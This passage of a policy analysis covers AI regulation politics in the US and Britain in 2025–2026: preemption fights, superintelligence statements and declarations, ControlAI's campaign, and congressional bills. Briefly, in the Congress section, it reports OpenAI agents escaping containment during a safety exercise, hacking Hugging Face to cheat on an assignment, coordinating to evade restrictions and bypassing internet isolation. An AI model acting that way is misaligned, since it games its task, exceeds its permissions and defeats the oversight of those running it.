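Republicans tried again within months. Quinlan (2025) reported in November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that they were circulating new language. Republican leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, as supporters of the catastrophic risk act had done with their measure in 2022, but could not get agreement.

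Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some of the money left over in the broadband program, though the White House said it would spare laws protecting children and consumers. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected within days. But the administration could still sue states, or withhold money and wait for them to give in.

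The federal government later took two more steps, again without enacting a statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that existing federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

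The administration has come closest to success with Colorado's act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, the kind of mild measure that Illinois Republicans had accepted in 2019. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they were probably not the only cause, because Colorado had been reconsidering the law before the order.

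The order did little to discourage legislators in other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that states led by both parties were restricting chatbots. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had counted 1,134 bills and 131 new laws in 2025. In May 2026, the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

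The Illinois legislature voted almost unanimously for a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to plan against catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check that they follow their plans. An audit is a heavier burden than the reporting rule that lost some Republican votes in 2021. Perhaps legislators care more about how a bill defines the problem than about how much it demands of companies, since a biological attack does not revive an old argument about race. The bill may also have won support because it burdens only a few companies and the leading AI developers are based in other states.

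In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts sought a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Important members of both parties attacked it. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, applied only to developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected minors and regulated the businesses that use AI.

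On November 19, after the Democrats' victory in the midterms, Trahan published an outline that replaced this bar with "floor preemption." Suppose federal law gives developers ten days to report a dangerous incident and one state gives them three. Ordinary preemption would override the state's stricter deadline. Floor preemption would let the state keep it, but a state that allowed thirty days would have to accept the federal limit of ten. Someone would still have to decide whether a state rule requiring faster but less detailed reports was "more protective."

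A federal floor, which states could exceed, offers companies much less than they wanted because they would still have to check fifty sets of rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard could follow. Trump would have to sign that standard unless two-thirds of each chamber supported it.

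### What the opponents of preemption agreed on

The 2025 coalition agreed that states should keep their power to regulate AI while Congress had no rules to replace theirs. It had no common position on what the rules should be, or even on whether preemption was wrong in principle. Blackburn said states should not be blocked "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on subjects such as children's online safety. Cantwell hoped for a national framework that protected consumers and sped up American leadership in AI. Governor Sanders of Arkansas defended the authority of governors, which her state could use to regulate AI strictly or not at all.

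A federal floor would test these differences. It suits a Democrat who wants California to go further than Washington. But a Republican governor who opposed the moratorium on states' rights grounds could object to the floor for the same reason, because it would impose federal duties in states that had chosen to have none. People who dislike a bill for different reasons can still block it together, but they would have to agree on a text to pass a law of their own.

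### Will AI become an ordinary party issue?

The economist Arnold Kling expects such alliances to matter little in the end, according to *AIPolitics 19* by the political scientist Kyle Saunders. Kling argues that AI matters deeply to only one large group of voters, the college-educated core of the Democratic Party. He expects that group to take up opposition to AI alongside existing causes such as opposing Trump and immigration enforcement, partly because AI threatens the value of a college degree. He predicts that anyone who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be booed out of the hall.

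Saunders agrees that ordinary voters will mostly split over AI along existing party lines, as they did over trade and immigration, but sees politicians, donors and policy staff dividing differently. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders places the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley among the critics of AI, and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman and the Republican donor Peter Thiel among its supporters. The critics in the two parties describe the villain in similar terms but want different remedies. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, targeted mergers, while Hawley has focused on the legal immunity of online platforms and on banning TikTok.

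For legislators, the four triggers fit the record better than absorption does. If AI had joined the existing party fight, Republican governors would have backed a Republican president's advisers in 2025, and Illinois Republicans would have opposed new duties for AI developers in 2026. The triggers also explain why Colorado's insurance bill did divide the parties, whereas absorption alone would predict the same split on nearly every AI bill. However, a trigger is easy to find after a vote, and nobody has yet used the four to predict a series of votes.

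The evidence among voters is mixed. Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans, as Kling would expect, but opposition to data centers has grown in both parties. Saunders notes that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half their city council over a data center, and that the angriest resistance has come from rural, Republican areas. Kling's explanation also fits poorly with differences by age. Older Democrats dislike AI more than younger ones do, although younger people have more of their careers ahead of them and so more to lose if a degree becomes less valuable.

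Jacobson and colleagues do not expect the early cooperation to last by itself either. They think the opportunity for it narrows as developers learn to lobby and vague worries become specific proposals. The executive order adds a strong partisan cue, because a Republican legislator who defends state AI laws now opposes an order Trump signed. Republican-led states kept passing such laws in the first six months after the order. If they stop over the next two years, the case for absorption will be much stronger.

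## Cross-party statements on superintelligence in the United States and Britain

The opponents of preemption only had to remove a provision, so they never had to write down what they agreed on. Since 2023, campaigners worried about superintelligence have tried to write statements that people who agree on little else can support.

Their model was the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized. Most of the prominent signers were AI scientists or company heads. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Politicians were nearly absent. At the end of 2024 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza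 and a coauthor in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

Nobody could easily accuse those signers of not understanding the technology. But they had promised nothing, and the companies kept building more capable models.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the leading signers. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and there was "strong public buy-in."

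Bengio signed again, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories in total. Like the four people who wrote the 2007 article on nuclear abolition, the best-known political signers no longer held office.

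The signers disagreed about what the statement called for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban." Bengio talked about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence," while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary.

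Those differences don't matter while nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. But if most AI researchers one day agreed that a particular design was safe, Bengio might support going ahead, while Moore would presumably still object. The sentence also left open who would judge the consensus, how anyone would measure buy-in, and whether one country should stop if others did not.

The last of these was probably the hardest to agree on. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an event at the Capitol with American and Chinese scientists and urged the two countries to cooperate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI," according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The article describes Bannon as influential in spreading worry about AI on the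 right, but calls Sanders the only prominent politician then seeking serious international cooperation.

The institute released a poll with the statement in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." His figure counts everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure.

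American officials warned that a ban would hurt innovation and competitiveness, and Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* predicted little practical effect without government backing. Trump signed his order against state AI laws seven weeks after the launch, so Bannon's signature had evidently not changed the White House's position.

### Thirty-three principles

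In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, the danger of concentrated power, family and other human relationships, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles, probably because the copy on the institute's page for the drafting meeting lists one twice.

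Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the coalition drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute dates that meeting to January 26–28. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel and did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, activists who had recruited Sanders to run for president, and Trump-supporting commentators. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but could not reveal who had said it.

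The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had drawn up 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other events because of their size and money. Leaving the companies out probably made unions and parents' groups more willing to trust the process. It also meant that nobody making the agreement ran an AI laboratory that they could restrain.

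At least 94 percent of attendees approved each principle in the final text. The figure is high partly because the institute chose the attendees and the figure excludes positions dropped from the text.

The declaration doesn't assign principles to groups, but the groups' public positions suggest who wanted what.

| Group | Main concern | Principles that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Jobs and who gets the gains | Broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work |
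| Churches and family groups | Faith, family and children | AI should not supplant family or faith communities; no legal personhood for AI; no emotional exploitation of children |
| Progressives | Corporate power | No AI monopolies; rights over personal data; no undue company influence over regulation |
| Conservatives | Liberty and favors for big business | No curbs on speech or religious practice; no government bailouts |
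| AI safety researchers | Loss of control | No superintelligence until the two conditions of 2025 are met; off-switches; no self-replicating systems |

Some of the wording lets progressives and conservatives agree for different reasons. The principle on monopolies lists three objections to them, that they "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship." A progressive can endorse the first and a small-business conservative the last. Supporters also gave different reasons for their support. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families." Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, complained about the distribution of wealth and companies' contempt for putting protection before profits.

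Only one of the declaration's 33 principles is about superintelligence, and the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear anywhere, so a teachers' union could sign it without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone. This wording fits a wider change of strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that advocates were now turning to social media videos and popular anger at AI companies. The Seismic Foundation, which signed the declaration, had found that extinction ranked last in its message tests.

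Some supporters still had reservations. In the Future of Life Institute's dated copy of the declaration, signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, added its own statement calling for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, neither of which is among the 33 principles. It also refused to accept that AI adoption was inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. People from the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union appear on the meeting page, but neither organization is on the list of signers.

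By December 2026 that list had 908 individuals and 313 organizations. The number of organizations is a poor guide to the coalition's strength, since it includes Travel By Crystal and Hoffmann-Beer Homes and counts several names twice. The American Federation of Teachers matters more than most of the other organizations combined.

The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Sixty-nine percent supported the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and 9 percent opposed it. When voters had to choose between two overall visions, 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Trump's chose the one with humans in charge. That vision also included protected children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, while the alternative offered fast progress and few rules. In the institute's description, neither option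 mentioned China, which had split the public in Politico's poll.

### Briefing Parliament one member at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, approached sitting legislators directly. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in the British Parliament. About three staff members wrote to politicians, briefed those who agreed to meet on the risk of extinction, and asked them to publicly support a short statement. They then encouraged the politicians who supported it to speak, table amendments and seek debates.

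ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by citing the scientists and company heads who had called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, in nearly the same words as the 2023 statement. It praises specialized AI for science and medicine, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

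| Text | Organizer | Main signers | Demand | Mentions extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Scientists and company heads | Make the risk a global priority | Yes |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Scientists, media figures, clergy, former officials | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Not in the sentence itself |
| March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Unions, faith groups, activists, scientists | The same prohibition and 32 other principles | No |
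| British campaign | ControlAI | Sitting legislators | Binding rules for the most powerful systems | Yes, citing others |

California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reports that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. The two most prominent were Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quotes the group's warning that superintelligence could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons." By May 5, 2026, the campaign had 125 supporters, and its growth had slowed from about eight new supporters a month to about five. Ninety-three of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

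About 48.5 percent of the politicians who took a meeting and did not already support the campaign later signed its statement. The figure comes from lgonza's article, whose writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and it excludes politicians who ignored the invitation. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction, because dozens did so in private and then signed a text that mentions it.

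In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell from Labour's left and Desmond Swayne from the Conservative right.

On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursor technologies and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control," borrowing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. Sobel, a Labour politician, was presenting the bill as a defense of national sovereignty, which is the kind of moral reframing Feinberg and Willer studied.

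Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party signers, including 15 former ministers. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

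Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, wanted restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). In mid-November he was preparing to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject.

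So far the campaign has produced debates, an amendment and a bill, but no binding rule. Burnham gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, which Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in the Lords, called significant (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). There is no evidence that ControlAI caused this decision, and Parliament's human rights committee was also demanding an AI law (The News International, 2026, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*). In October ministers still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

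The British case suggests that party hostility is only one obstacle. A government with a Commons majority largely decides which bills get time, so it can ignore a cross-party group that would be valuable in the American Senate. ControlAI's rivals concentrated on ministers. lgonza's article counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. An earlier British campaign for a binding climate law, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, succeeded only after 412 MPs had signed in support, about 200,000 people had written to Parliament, and the government had then adopted the idea as its own.

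### Arguments over very broad alliances

Critics can point out that signing a statement commits a person to little. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched the AI company xAI later that year. Republicans in the Climate Solutions Caucus had likewise joined a cause and then voted against its main remedy.

In Britain, 93 members of the two Houses had endorsed ControlAI's general statement by May, more than 70 asked for a ban in September, and 11 co-sponsored the shutdown amendment. These figures allow only a rough comparison, because the groups overlap only in part and peers cannot sponsor amendments in the Commons. Still, the request for a ban with prison sentences kept more support than one would expect if the first signers had not been serious.

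Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the American text but missed the New Orleans meeting. She accepts that a declaration is only a beginning, saying, "You start with a statement of principles." She told Nguyen that her union could exert only limited pressure alone, and that an alliance with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents would worry lawmakers more.

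A broad coalition can also hide disagreement, as the signers of the 2025 statement showed when they explained it. Berger wants heavy investment in British AI as well as limits on superintelligence, and these aims are compatible only if somebody distinguishes the AI to be funded from the superintelligence to be limited. Javorsky's answer is a remark she kept hearing in New Orleans, that people would lose the chance to argue about their other issues if they got AI wrong.

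That is a good reason to postpone arguments about taxes or abortion, but a weaker one for postponing arguments about AI itself. A law on AI has to settle questions such as who decides that a system is safe and what to do about China. Sobel's bill had to define the systems it would ban, as did the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in Congress.

A controversial signer may also drive others away. A progressive who trusts Bengio may balk at a list with Bannon on it, and a Trump supporter may feel the same about Rice. The organizers are betting that a mixed list gives neither party a clear cue to oppose the text. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's program, compared the issue to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose. Research on climate messages gives some reason to doubt this approach, since Republicans in Merkley and Stecula's experiment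 reacted partly against what Democrats said. The institute polled people on its principles but not on its signers, so the poll can't show which effect is larger.

One attempt at a joint organization, Humans First, went badly. In March 2026 Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, took part in one of its meetings in a New York church hall. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the cross-party experiment had ended a month later. It also raises the suspicion that the group made a campaign started by effective altruists, a movement whose donors have funded much work on AI risk, look conservative. People can sign a joint statement without sharing staff, money or a public identity, so one group's failure is limited evidence against such statements.

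Weingarten's argument depends on whether lawmakers believe the signers will act together at elections. The Future of Life Institute accompanied the declaration with an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in five states. As a charity, it cannot endorse candidates, so others would have to threaten politicians' seats.

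## Congress after the AI researchers' warnings of September 2026

Within three days of a warning about human extinction in September 2026, much of Congress was asking what to do, whereas the campaigns for joint statements had won politicians over one signature or briefing at a time. On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months there, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in the company when he quit to raise the alarm.

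Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. They were building the technology they warned about, so nobody could easily call them ignorant of it or hostile to it.

### What Congress already had to worry about

Coxon's post came after a summer of security failures. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On July 31 the consumer group Public Citizen asked for an immediate congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

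Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, had been talking about extinction for months. In May, he asked Trump and Xi Jinping to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, and reminded them that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated over nuclear weapons (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). On September 3, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.

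Some members of Congress were reacting to the hacking that month, some to the prediction, and many probably to both, so the post can't explain everything Congress did.

### The first week

By September 11, dozens of members had called for urgent action. Solender reports that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking to reduce its risks. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency."

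The leaders who decide what reaches the floor showed much less interest. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to back a special committee on AI if his party won the majority.

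Many Democrats were already describing AI as an issue to take up in 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said Republicans "should be ashamed" of doing nothing for four years. The criticism was fair to make in an election year, but it gave Republicans a reason to treat the subject as a campaign attack.

One senior Democrat, the ranking minority member of a House committee, did not believe the warning at all. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, speaking anonymously to Solender, and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Gary Marcus had made a similar complaint from outside politics. A single anonymous remark doesn't show how many legislators share this view, though those who do have little reason to say so publicly when most voters are worried.

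The same lawmaker, who did not believe Coxon's prediction, still supported a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" to have staff study the subject in depth when a committee could do it for them.

Over the following weekend, the heads of the leading AI companies came close to agreeing with the researchers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down. Their proposals depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Each firm could have slowed down alone, but none wanted to fall behind the others.

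Johnson told CNN that Sunday that Congress should "not smother American innovation." On Monday, September 14, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX," and compared it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The comparison was a clear partisan cue. Republicans remember the impeachments as attacks on their side, and Trump was inviting them to see warnings about AI the same way.

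### Four routes to a law

Some Republicans kept working with Democrats anyway. The day after Trump's post, Solender reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders to hold a vote on a bill the two had introduced in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were also promoting their bill. Another pair of representatives was founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus also hoped to start work on federal rules.

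| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Announced September 3 without its full text |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
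| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | A shutdown control that a person can activate in any AI system | No law by December |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks | Senators of both parties | A federal framework, still under negotiation in September | No law by December |

Sanders and Casar proposed by far the most extensive measures. Their release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a ban that would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can subvert commands to shut down. A cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

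Sanders and Casar's ban would be permanent, while the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a conditional one. Someone who hoped to build superintelligence safely one day could therefore sign the statement and oppose the bill.

Hawley and Blumenthal would first collect evidence through a testing program in the Energy Department, which already looks after American nuclear weapons. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, their bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Those who refused to take part or deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including an assessment of existential risks. LegisTrack adds that the program would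 expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and that if the government found an existential threat, its options could include nationalization.

A conservative Republican was sponsoring a bill that raised the possibility of the government taking over AI systems. But nationalization would be one option in a future plan that Congress could ignore. Sanders and Casar wanted their pause immediately, and no Republican joined them in announcing it. They talked more openly about catastrophe than the other bills' sponsors and also demanded more, so the lack of a Republican sponsor doesn't show that talk of catastrophe deterred Republicans.

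In September, Hawley and Blumenthal based their case mostly on past events. They told Senate leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such systems could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure." A senator could accept this argument without believing that AI might kill anyone.

The kill switch is intuitively appealing, and Lieu and Moran could explain it in a sentence. It would help only if someone noticed the problem in time and the system could not interfere with the switch. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, and the agents had been coordinating to get around the company's restrictions. A developer would therefore need monitoring as well as a switch.

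The Senate Commerce Committee talks probably had the best chance of producing a bill quickly, because members of both parties were negotiating a text. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

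OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted AI regulation, but they disagreed about the rules under negotiation in the Commerce talks. Their disagreement suggests that regulating AI is harder than Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had implied. He had called it "so straightforward" compared with cutting the deficit, because even the industry wanted rules.

### What twenty organizations would accept

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to set out the least they expected from a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group that signed the letter, published it. The signers made three main demands:

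- The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should test advanced models, and companies should not be able to opt out.
- Federal rules should be a floor, leaving states free to go further.

The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, signed as an individual. No union or church signed, so the group was narrower than the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but a Senate committee could more easily write its demands into a bill.

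The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The word "plausibly" let groups that mainly work on consumer protection or elections sign alongside people who consider extinction likely. The Institute for Family Studies also signed, although its own objections to AI had more to do with families than with existential risk.

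The signers compromised more on remedies. In the letter, they did not ask for a ban on superintelligence or a worldwide halt. They also left whistleblower protections and further rules for children's chatbots out of the minimum, though they said Congress should consider them. They could agree on this minimum because each remained free to ask for more.

The signers' dispute with the companies was mainly about power. They welcomed AI companies' recent promises of openness but wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. They accused the companies of hiding some incidents in which the companies had lost control of unreleased models. At the White House two weeks later, the executives showed that they too accepted outside checks, but on terms that left each company in charge.

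### The White House accord

On September 29, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump hosted the leaders of the main AI companies and published a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signers as Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

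The accord's name is misleading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here broadly means AI, in line with the president's preferred term. The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The accord's safeguards apply to AI systems that the companies already make, but a voter who hears that they have signed an accord on superintelligence may think they have agreed on how to handle machines far more capable than people.

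The signers said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and described four layers of protection. Internal controls should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an outside auditor should verify that they work, and an independent committee of each company's board should read the auditor's reports and make sure problems get fixed. Company representatives would also meet regularly to develop common standards.

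| Question | Coalition letter, September 16 | Accord, September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards? | The government | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Must a company submit to an outside audit? | Yes, by law | No, but the signers endorsed audits |
| Who acts on a bad report? | Federal authorities, by enforcing the standards | A committee of the company's own board |
| What happens if a company breaks its word? | Legal enforcement | No legal penalty |

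Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Some of those safeguards had failed. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

The accord could still be useful. A board that ignores a critical audit may struggle to explain that to shareholders or a court, and common standards could later become the basis of a law. The text vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations." Zuckerberg said the companies did not intend the accord to be "the only thing that we will ever do," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

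Amodei likewise told reporters it was only "a start," a remark that Democrats who want a law can cite. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as an accomplishment, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Republicans who want to avoid the subject can cite Sacks and say the president has dealt with it.

Trump had not changed his mind about regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he supported building data centers quickly despite local objections and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu reports that around the same time, Anthropic warned prospective investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect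 themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of sincere belief than Coxon's decision to give up his equity.

### From bills to committees

With the House in recess and the president satisfied by a voluntary agreement, attention moved to who in Congress should handle AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed a bipartisan select committee (a panel Congress creates for a particular subject) within days of Coxon's post, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources said the idea had wide support, although some members feared it would take work from existing committees.

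*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026) found Congress and the president "far from consensus" in late October. Baird wanted a commission with members from both parties and from outside government, and cited the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. That commission examined a disaster that had already happened, whereas an AI commission would have to judge forecasts on which experts disagree, and its members might be divided in the same way.

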